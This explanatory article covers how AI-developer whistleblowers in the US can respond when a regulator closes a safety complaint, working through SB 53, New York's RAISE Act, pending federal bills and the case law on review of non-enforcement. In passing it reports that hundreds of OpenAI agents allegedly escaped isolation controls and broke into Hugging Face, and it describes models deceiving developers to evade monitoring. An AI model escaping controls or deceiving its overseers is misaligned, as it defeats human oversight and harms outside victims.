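# How AI developer whistleblowers can contest a regulator's dismissal of a safety complaint

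## In what ways can a regulator end a whistleblower's case?

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their own employer, to someone with the power to act on it. This is often a regulator, a public body that can investigate companies and fine or sue those that break the law. Regulators do not pursue every report, and whether a whistleblower can contest the end of a case depends first on which decision the regulator took.

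The problem is new in artificial intelligence (AI) because regulators had hardly any AI safety law to enforce until recently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) now requires large frontier developers (companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's counterpart takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has already invited workers at AI companies to send in confidential complaints, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

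AI developer whistleblowers are current or former employees or contractors of an AI developer. They can bring two kinds of complaint. A safety complaint is a report to a regulator that a company's conduct is dangerous or breaks a safety law. A retaliation complaint is a claim that an employer punished someone for reporting. A dismissal is a regulator's decision to close a complaint without enforcing the law, whether or not it investigated first.

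### An invented case

In this fictional case, an evaluator at a large frontier developer in California tests models for dangerous abilities before release. She is an employee, which matters because California's whistleblower statutes do not cover contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. She finds that the company skipped steps in its published safety framework and tells the California Attorney General. After eight weeks, the office closes the file with a short letter that gives no reasons. The company has not punished her, and its next model is due four months later.

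So far, the whistleblower's only dispute is about the company's conduct. If the company fired her, she would have a second dispute, about the firing, which would go to different officials and depend on different facts. She could lose the first and still win the second, because a company that fully followed its framework may still have acted unlawfully by firing an employee who had reasonable cause to believe it hadn't.

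Real cases also mix safety and retaliation questions. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for misconduct, which she denies. Determining whether the launch was dangerous would not settle why OpenAI fired her, or vice versa.

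### Four decisions

A headline reporting that officials have "thrown out" a whistleblower's case could describe any of four decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | What the whistleblower loses | Whom a challenge is against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a safety complaint | The regulator that enforces the safety law | The prospect that the state will act against the company | The regulator |
| Dismissing a retaliation complaint | A labour or whistleblower agency | A public investigation, and the agency's help in recovering a job or pay | Usually the employer |
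| Dropping a lawsuit brought in the government's name | In US federal cases, the Department of Justice | The lawsuit, and a share of any money recovered | The government, in the court that has the lawsuit |
| Refusing a reward | The agency that runs the reward programme | Money | The agency |

The regulator has closed the evaluator's safety complaint, but she has not lost wages or her job because of it. If she challenges the closure in court, her opponent is the public office she had hoped would take her side, and the company need not appear. She cannot sue the company in the office's place, because under SB 53 only the Attorney General can seek penalties in court for a breach of the framework.

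A whistleblower whose retaliation complaint is dismissed usually has more options, because the dispute is with the employer and another body can hear it. US federal employees, for example, first take their complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates it. If the office ends its investigation, or if 120 days pass, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that can order the employing agency to put things right, and from there to a federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). At each stage, the issue is whether the disclosure contributed to the firing, demotion or other penalty. Remedies for private employees vary more. They can typically sue the employer or complain to an agency, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*,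 and SB 53 allows safety staff at frontier developers to sue over reprisals. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that a federal bill to protect AI insiders was still pending in November 2026.

In a qui tam action, a private person, called the relator, sues a company on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered, usually over fraud against public funds. If the Department of Justice declines to take over the lawsuit, the relator can continue alone. To end the case, the department must ask the court to dismiss it, and the court must agree. The relator can oppose that request.

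A regulator generally refuses a reward after a case has succeeded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays whistleblowers a percentage of the penalties that their information helps it collect. A person it turns down may have been right about the company and seen it punished, in which case the dispute is only over whether their information earned the money. SB 53 offers no reward, so the evaluator can't be refused one. AI insiders have still gone to the SEC. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to it to argue that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke securities rules.

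### What a court can be asked to do

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful. The judge considers whether the regulator stayed within its powers and followed the required procedure, a narrower question than whether it should have pursued the company. A whistleblower who wins will often get only a new decision from the same regulator, which may dismiss the complaint again on better grounds.

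To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which means she has suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy. This is a serious obstacle for the evaluator, because the skipped steps raise a risk for the public at large and the closure did not injure her in particular. An employee who has lost her salary does not face this obstacle. State courts set their own rules on who may sue.

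A private right of action is a statutory right that lets a private person sue the violator directly. SB 53 provides one for reprisals but not for breaches of the safety framework. Lawyers also use the phrase a little more loosely. The Congressional Research Service, for example, applies it to a federal employee's right to go before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is not a court.

Under several federal statutes, a judge hears a retaliation claim de novo after an agency has dismissed it, which means the judge decides it afresh and gives no weight to the agency's opinion of the evidence. But a court reviewing a regulator's decision to close a safety complaint usually gives the regulator's opinion considerable weight.

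### Why regulators close safety complaints

The simplest reason for a regulator to close a case is that the company broke no law. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger even when there is no violation, but this protection does not give the office receiving the report power to act. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

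The evaluator's complaint is stronger than that, since failing to comply with one's own framework is itself a violation. But the company wrote the framework. If the text commits it to outside testing "where appropriate", a release without outside testing may be within the rules. The company may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A state lawyer may therefore think the framework allowed the company to skip the step she reported.

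A regulator may also close a case because the evidence is weak, which isn't necessarily the insider's fault. An evaluator may know that her own team did not run a test, but not whether another team did. The documents that would settle the question belong to the company, and nondisclosure agreements make people reluctant to attach them to a complaint. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, according to the institute's guide to whistleblower legislation. This protection is least useful to an insider who is sure of a danger but doesn't know whether it breaks the law.

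The same office had better evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company over a July attack in which about 700 of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a 26 August report that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them, and the state served a subpoena on 30 September. The state sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena, so eight weeks is not necessarily too short for a serious review. But Bonta's lawyers started with a victim and a published admission, while the evaluator can offer them only an omission that has not yet led to any identifiable harm.

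Expertise matters more in her case for the same reason. An office needs people who understand evaluations to judge whether a missing one left a real danger unexamined. In early 2026 the institute was still saying that California had to give both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, access to specialised knowledge. A lawyer without it may find the company's explanation and the insider's objection equally plausible, and take the easy course of closing the file.

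Even a well-staffed regulator with good evidence has to choose among cases. This freedom to choose is called enforcement discretion, and legislatures often write it into statute. Under California's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, the Attorney General refers calls to the state's whistleblower hotline to the appropriate authority for "review and possible investigation". SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but the office "may review" reports from members of the public. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate an insider's complaint, answer it or give reasons. The penalty for a breach of the framework also cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with revenue above $500 million, so a regulator may decide to use its lawyers on other cases.

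Political direction is the hardest reason to detect, because no closing letter is likely to mention it. California elects its attorney general, and the heads of many federal agencies answer to the president. The AI industry is also important to California's economy. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and reports that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. An office may also have past decisions to defend. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups had asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement that let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring, citing new evidence from a trial. None of this proves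 that politics has closed any file, and six months after that request Bonta sued OpenAI, though over a different matter. The evaluator would be wrong to assume that the industry's money explains her letter.

### Why the insider may still be right

Most of these reasons have no bearing on whether the company did what the whistleblower alleged. For example, a regulator may close a case because it lacks staff or because another case looks more urgent. A closure is evidence against the allegation only if the regulator investigated first, and even then only to the extent that investigators could examine what happened.

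Investigators may learn only part of what a company knows. According to the state's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the figures are right, people inside the company knew of some fifty incidents that no outsider could have checked. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. If a subpoena and a formal investigation can leave questions open, an eight-week review of one employee's complaint can too.

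A complaint may also fail because the danger it reports is real but not illegal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Sayidali and colleagues write that ordinary whistleblower statutes didn't help the signatories because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet". SB 53 has narrowed that gap but not closed it, because it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm happens in one of a few listed ways.

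The law itself may also be open to argument. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its latest model release, and that OpenAI disputed the claim. A regulator that closes such a case has adopted one reading of the statute or the framework, and a court might adopt another.

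A whistleblower can be mistaken, since she sees only part of the company and the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is very hard for anyone to estimate. She cannot tell from the regulator's dismissal letter why it closed her case, and the reason affects what she can do next. If the regulator thought her evidence was thin, another document might reopen the case. If it read the framework as the company does, she needs a legal argument, and new documents will not help. If it had more urgent work, neither is likely to change its mind before the model is released.

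## What can an AI developer's insider do today when a US regulator closes the complaint?

The evaluator can complain to the California Attorney General again, take her facts to other regulators, or use her company's internal reporting channel. She cannot appeal, because SB 53 gives insiders no right to have a closed safety complaint reopened or explained, and neither of the main AI bills before Congress would create one. Much therefore depends on whether another office has the power to punish the conduct she reports.

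### What SB 53 lets her report

SB 53 protects "covered employees", which it defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities. An engineer who runs the company's servers and notices that a test never took place probably doesn't, so he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves intact for employees outside the safety teams.

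The narrow definition has drawn criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments reduced who was eligible, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objected that the law fails to protect most people who work at AI companies. The definition matters less for a closed complaint than for a firing, because it decides who can sue under SB 53 after retaliation but does not limit whose information the Attorney General may use. The office could bring a case on evidence from the server engineer or a journalist.

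A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers. She must have reasonable cause for her belief, but it doesn't have to be correct.

The act's test for danger is demanding. The harm must reach a threshold for casualties or damage, and it must come from one of three kinds of incident. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it escapes the control of its developer or user. In the third, it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity of the federal government, so an insider worried about a federal agency's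 lawful use of a model would need another basis for the report.

The evaluator can avoid all this by reporting that steps in the framework were skipped, which is a violation whether or not anyone was likely to die. Bloomberg Government's article leaves out reports of such violations when it describes the law as protecting only people who report catastrophic risk.

She may also have a better complaint in four months. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. If the report describes tests that she knows nobody ran, she can point to a specific false statement in a public document, and the Attorney General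 will have less need to interpret the phrase "where appropriate". The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The bigger drawback is timing, since the company may not publish the report until the day it releases the model.

### What the Attorney General has to do

SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate a covered employee's report, explain the office's decisions or reconsider a report it has closed. The office's only fixed duty towards these reports is to send the Legislature and the Governor, from 1 January 2027, a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the ones it has reviewed. The yearly report does not have to state how many reports the office closed, how long it took or why it closed them, and it can omit any that nobody at the office reviewed.

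The evaluator can still write back. SB 53 doesn't limit repeat complaints or treat a closing letter as final, so she can send a new document or ask which part of her account the office found inadequate. She has reason not to wait a year, because general limitation periods restrict how long the state has to sue. She can also ask the office to pass her report on. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. An overworked office might agree to forward a report it doesn't intend to pursue, but it may refuse, and she cannot compel it.

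The state's Office of Emergency Services is a weaker alternative. It takes reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, and a skipped test is not one. Most of the incidents the statute lists involve actual harm, either death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the evaluator learned of such deception, she could report it before anyone was hurt, though the office could decline to review her report.

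Outsiders can learn very little about how the Attorney General handles insiders' complaints. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which protects the people who wrote them but also stops journalists from comparing a report with the office's decision to close it. The public will have no official count of insider complaints until the first yearly report comes out, and the yearly reports may not show how any single complaint ended. The November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't show how the office handles these complaints either, because the state built its public case on the company's own admissions.

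A watchdog group can publish its own complaint, as one did in February 2026 when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but it has no more right to an answer than an insider does. SB 53 does not provide for complaints from such groups, and they cannot sue for its civil penalty for missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework.

### The company's own channel

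Large frontier developers must run an internal process through which covered employees can anonymously report the same dangers and violations, and a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. The company must give the employee monthly updates on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a disclosure accuses.

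So the evaluator has a right to more information from the company she is accusing than from the state. She can still use the company's channel after the Attorney General closes her file, and it is worth doing even if she expects nothing from the investigation, because her allegation would reach the directors within about three months, before the next release. The monthly updates would also leave a record of what the company knew, which could matter a great deal if the release report later describes the missing tests as done.

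The company judges itself in this process, though. SB 53 sets no deadline for the company's investigation and does not require the company to change anything. Anonymity may also offer little protection in practice. If only five people knew that a test was due, the company can narrow the source of a report about the missing test to those five.

The penalty clause that the Attorney General enforces does not mention a company's failure to run such a channel or send the updates. But the requirement is in the same Labor Code section as the ban on retaliation, and that section lets a covered employee ask a superior court for an injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. On a plain reading, she could ask a judge to order the company to operate the channel. The company would reply that legislators had only retaliation in mind, because the rest of the provision, including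 its rule on the burden of proof, concerns action against an employee. Even if she won, the order would cover only the reporting process, not the skipped tests.

### New York and Illinois

California's decision to close the file does not bind other states. On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who know of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to her office (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). Workers can use a secure online portal and may stay anonymous (Fingerlakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). An anonymous tip lowers the risk of retaliation, but if the office has no way to reach the sender, it cannot ask for supporting documents.

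The laws New York could enforce when James made this call fit the evaluator's case badly. Mondaq lists the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable security for personal data; the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking; and the office's broad civil authority. The office would have clear reason to look at a complaint from an insider who had seen customers' data exposed, but skipping a test for dangerous abilities breaks neither statute.

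That will change on 1 January 2027, when the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and also requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

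The act can apply to companies headquartered outside New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that it covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, which will include most models on general sale. If the evaluator's closing letter arrived in December 2026, the release due four months later would fall under New York's law as well as California's. She could then report a failure to follow the framework on that model to a second office, whose lawyers would assess it independently.

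New York is also building expertise that California may have lacked, to her disadvantage. On 17 November 2026 James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and to advise on investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the act, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks that companies submit. It is uncertain how much this will help in the spring, since James was still trying to hire lawyers for the unit in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

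New York's law gives an insider less than California's in one respect. An earlier version of the bill had a section prohibiting large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. In the final act, that section number is used for incident reporting. None of the headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns employees, insiders' complaints or what a complainant may expect from the state. The National Law Review lists duties only for developers.

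SB 53 does not fill this gap for a Californian. It protects her when she reports to people inside the company, to "a federal authority", or to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute means California's. For a tip to New York, she would have to look to the general whistleblower laws for protection. She should ask a lawyer whether they cover her before she uses the portal under her own name.

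Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. The audits could help an insider whose complaint failed for lack of proof, because an auditor checking the company's records against its framework may notice the missing test without her help. An Illinois employee cannot infer from The Paypers' comparison that the state copied California's whistleblower provisions.

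Other states that have sued AI companies have mostly relied on broader consumer protection laws, usually over harmful chatbot conversations. Legal 500 adds that a few have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that intruded into other organisations' websites, and that thirteen states will have new attorneys general in January 2027, some of whom campaigned on AI safety or related consumer issues. An insider who can show that a company misled the public about its testing has useful evidence for an attorney general's office, even in a state with no frontier AI law.

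### Federal offices

SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to a federal authority, so the evaluator can take her complaint to one without losing that protection. But no federal office polices catastrophic risk from AI models, so she would have to show that the conduct she reports also breaks a law that one does enforce.

| Federal office | What it can act on | How the skipped tests might fit |
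|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The company told customers or the public that it had followed its framework |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Deception of investors, and agreements that stop people from reporting to it | The company told investors that the tests had taken place |
| Department of Justice | Federal crimes, and fraud on the government | The company falsely certified the tests to win government work |
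| Bureau of Industry and Security | Exports of controlled chips, software and technology | No fit, unless the lapse let controlled technology go abroad |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Hazards to workers, and many retaliation complaints | No fit, because the danger is to the public |

The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) look like the most promising agencies to approach next, partly because SB 53 makes companies put their safety claims in writing. An insider can report even an unlisted company to the SEC, since securities fraud rules also cover private stock sales. Each agency also has discretion over enforcement, and a report may bring only another short letter or no reply.

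Recasting a safety complaint as a complaint about deception has a further problem. The offence is then the false statement, so a company might satisfy the regulator by correcting what it told customers or investors, and release the model without ever running the tests.

The evaluator could also write to a member of Congress. A committee can demand documents and question executives in public, though it cannot impose a penalty. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and it is unclear whether a legislator counts as one.

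### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would remove that doubt by naming members and committees of Congress as people an insider may report to. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in 2025, and H.R. 3460 is its counterpart in the House. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any line of work, and it sets no minimum number of casualties for a report. An insider could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology.

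The evaluator's case would not quite fit this list. A company that ignores its own framework breaks California law but not necessarily federal law, so she would have to argue that the missing tests were a failure to respond to a danger. That is harder to show than that the company skipped a step, although the bill would protect her if her belief was reasonable.

Under S. 1792, an insider whom the company had punished could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after a delay, sue. The Senate text has no rules for how an agency must handle the safety report itself, and it sets no deadline for an answer, requires no reasons and offers no way to contest a closure. The bill would help someone in the evaluator's position indirectly, because she could take the same facts to other agencies and then to Congress with federal protection each time.

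The bill was still pending in November 2026, despite a June amendment to the annual defence bill and a September request to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

The second proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as SB 53 does, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to records and staff and would have to describe any material deviation from the framework. The evaluator could point out the missing tests to the auditor, whose job would be to look for them. But the bill contains no whistleblower clause, so it would not itself protect her if her employer objected.

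Within 180 days of becoming law, the act would also give the public a confidential way to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its definition of these incidents is wider than California's, since it would include a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, but it would not cover a skipped test. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but "may review" one from the public, the same wording as in SB 53. An insider would probably have to use the public route, because the bill creates no separate one for employees.

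The House bill gives developers much more recourse than insiders when they disagree with the government. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer subject to a provisional order would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. If the developer later asked the Secretary to lift the order, it would get a decision within 14 days, with written reasons for any refusal. It could also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. An insider who had unsuccessfully urged the Secretary to issue an order would get no hearing or written reasons, and the bill gives her no route to that court.

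The bill could also leave state regulators less able to help her, because it would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require of companies, as well as the audits in Illinois. Lawyers would argue over whether "new" covers laws already in force when Congress acted. SB 53's ban on reprisals would probably survive, because the three areas concern what developers must disclose and have checked, not how they treat their staff. But one ground on which SB 53 protects a report is that the developer broke the act's rules, and if federal law displaced those rules, only the danger ground, which is much harder to meet, would be left.

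In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and could sue under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. SB 53 doesn't multiply penalties by day. This could help an insider whose own state had closed her complaint, because every state that opted in could enforce the same rule against the same company. But once the US Attorney General sued over a violation, no state could start its own case against the developer over that violation, and any state case already under way would have to wait.

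The House bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it in early September 2026 still awaiting action in the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, where it had been since 23 July. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and by then the New York and Illinois laws will be in force.

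## Why do US courts usually refuse to review a decision not to enforce?

Suppose the evaluator takes her facts to the Federal Trade Commission and gets another short letter closing the file. If she asked a federal court to review that decision, she would almost certainly lose before the judge considered whether the company had skipped the tests, because federal courts presume that they cannot review a regulator's refusal to enforce the law. The presumption comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lethal injections.

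### The prisoners' petition

Prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over the states' use of drugs approved for medical treatment in executions. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for this purpose and that untrained staff might cause painful deaths. They wanted the FDA to put warnings on the labels, arrange to seize the drugs from prisons and recommend the prosecution of everyone in the supply chain. The FDA's commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had power over executions, and said he would not use that power even if it did, because the agency usually acted on unapproved uses only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

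The prisoners sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which people challenge federal agencies in court. It lets anyone "adversely affected" by an agency's action seek judicial review and counts a failure to act as an action, though it exempts action "committed to agency discretion by law". The prisoners won in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, but the Supreme Court reversed without a dissent.

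Justice William Rehnquist (1985), in *Heckler v. Chaney*, read the exception to cover decisions for which a statute gives judges no meaningful standard. Courts normally assume that they can review an agency's actions, but Rehnquist reversed that assumption for refusals to enforce. An agency has to judge whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether it has enough staff and whether another case deserves them more, and it can weigh these questions better than a court can. A refusal also doesn't restrict the complainant's liberty or property, whereas an enforcement action uses government power against someone and gives a court something definite to examine. Finally, the decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which US courts have long left to the executive branch.

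The drug statute contained nothing to overcome the presumption. It authorised the FDA to investigate but did not specify when it had to. It also provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the Court did not read this as requiring the FDA to pursue every violator. The prisoners also pointed to a policy statement in which the FDA said it was "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. Rehnquist found the statement vague and noted that the FDA had attached it to a rule it never adopted.

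The presumption against review applies to decisions not to enforce, and the Court did not address refusals to make a rule. If an agency has the power to require certain tests of every developer, an insider who petitions it to do so would therefore be in a stronger position in court than one who asks it to punish a company for skipping them.

### Ways around the presumption

Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when an agency must act. The standard example is *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which a union member wanted the Secretary of Labor to sue to overturn a union election. The statute required the Secretary to investigate and, if he found probable cause that a violation had occurred, to sue within 60 days. The Supreme Court allowed review. Ten years later, Rehnquist explained that this statute had withdrawn the Secretary's discretion and given judges a test to apply.

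Few complainants have found another statute like the one in *Dunlop*. In 1987 two appeals courts considered clean-water provisions that say an official who finds a violation "shall" issue an order, and both held that officials could still choose not to. In 2000 District Judge Huvelle described *Dunlop* as a "narrow, if not unique" exception. The plaintiff before her had cited no other case in which a court reviewed a refusal to enforce, and *Dunlop* was decided before *Chaney*.

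A statutory duty to investigate helps complainants only a little more. Donald Greer, a Vietnam-era veteran, complained to the Department of Labor that his employer, a federal contractor, had ignored its obligations to veterans. The statute required the department to "promptly investigate" and "take appropriate action". Officials visited the company, interviewed managers and co-workers, and told Greer that they had too little evidence. He sued, arguing that he was contesting the investigation, not the refusal to enforce. O’Connor (2007), in *Greer v. Chao*, rejected the distinction because how thoroughly to investigate is itself an enforcement decision. She left open whether a court could step in if an investigation were feeble enough. So a complainant with a statute like Greer's might win if the agency had done nothing, but can't force it to investigate more thoroughly.

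According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* (2020), the D.C. Circuit looks to an agency's regulations and other binding statements, as well as statutes, for standards that limit its discretion. A whistleblower may therefore find grounds for review in the agency's own complaint rules, although general promises of prompt or careful handling are unlikely to be enough.

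Whistleblowers can also try to overcome the presumption by showing that the agency refused only because it misread the law. This looks promising for AI insiders, since an agency may well dismiss a complaint because it believes its statute does not cover AI models. *Chaney* did not decide whether courts can review a refusal based "solely" on an agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction. Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, listed such refusals among those the ruling did not protect from review.

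The difficulty is the word "solely". The FDA's commissioner had doubted his jurisdiction but also invoked his discretion, and the Court relied on the discretion without deciding whether his doubts were right. The D.C. Circuit went further in 2018 and 2021, in two cases about the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. It held that courts cannot review a dismissal that rests even partly on discretion, according to End Citizens United, a political group that later brought a similar case. Under these rulings, an agency can prevent review of a legal error by also citing its limited resources.

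The last main exception is abdication, meaning a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency has given up its statutory duty. The Court mentioned this exception in a footnote in *Chaney*, citing *Adams v. Richardson*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit case about federal funding of segregated schools, but did not say whether it would allow such a claim. The Ninth Circuit in 1986, the Eighth Circuit in Greer's case and the Eleventh Circuit in 2023 each acknowledged the possibility but found no such policy in the case before them. One closed file is poor evidence of a policy, so a whistleblower at an AI developer would need something like an instruction telling agency staff not to open cases against AI developers. She is unlikely to have that unless someone at the agency discloses it.

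Brennan also mentioned rarer situations, including a refusal that violates someone's constitutional rights and a refusal made in return for a bribe.

### Two whistleblowers' cases

In 2011 David Stone and Thomas Carroll told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that more than 330 entities in the mortgage industry were avoiding tax. Some funds that hold mortgages pay no income tax as long as substantially all their assets qualify. Stone and Carroll alleged that the industry had separated the loans from the property that secured them, so the funds no longer met this condition. An IRS employee who audited such funds concluded that the information had merit and recommended examining a sample. The agency declined, recording that it did not dispute the allegations but would need significant resources to check the title to every loan.

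Stone sued in 2022 with Carroll's widow and a third whistleblower, David Depadro. In *Stone v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Jordan 2023), the Eleventh Circuit held that it could not review the decision, even if the IRS had conclusively found the funds in violation. The whistleblowers had also relied on a 2012 internal memorandum that set expected times for handling tips. The court gave it no weight because it reflected no instruction from Congress and allowed for exceptions. The case is a discouraging precedent for the evaluator because the IRS already believed its informants, so better evidence would not have helped them.

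Roger Wood's case, by contrast, began with a retaliation complaint. Wood was an electrician at a chemical weapons destruction plant on a Pacific atoll. He complained repeatedly about safety, and in November 1990 federal inspectors cited the plant for serious violations. In February 1991 the company fired him for refusing to enter a toxic area without new corrective lenses in his mask. Under the workplace safety law he could not sue the company himself, so he had to ask the Secretary of Labor to sue. Regional investigators concluded that the firing was illegal and recommended a lawsuit. In May 1996 the Labor Department's national leadership refused, saying that the law did not protect his refusal to work and that the army's authority over the site would complicate the litigation.

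Wood relied on the statute's wording, which says that if the Secretary "determines" that an employer has retaliated, he "shall" sue. Huvelle accepted that Wood's facts might make a forceful argument for suing, but held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply and that *Chaney* barred the case. In *Wood v. Chao*, Henderson (2001) upheld the dismissal for the D.C. Circuit on the simpler ground that the Secretary had never determined that the firing was illegal. The regional investigators had, but the decision was not theirs to make. Henderson's reasoning shows a weakness in statutes of this kind, because an agency whose duty to sue begins only when it finds a violation can avoid that duty by not making the finding.

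### Reward decisions

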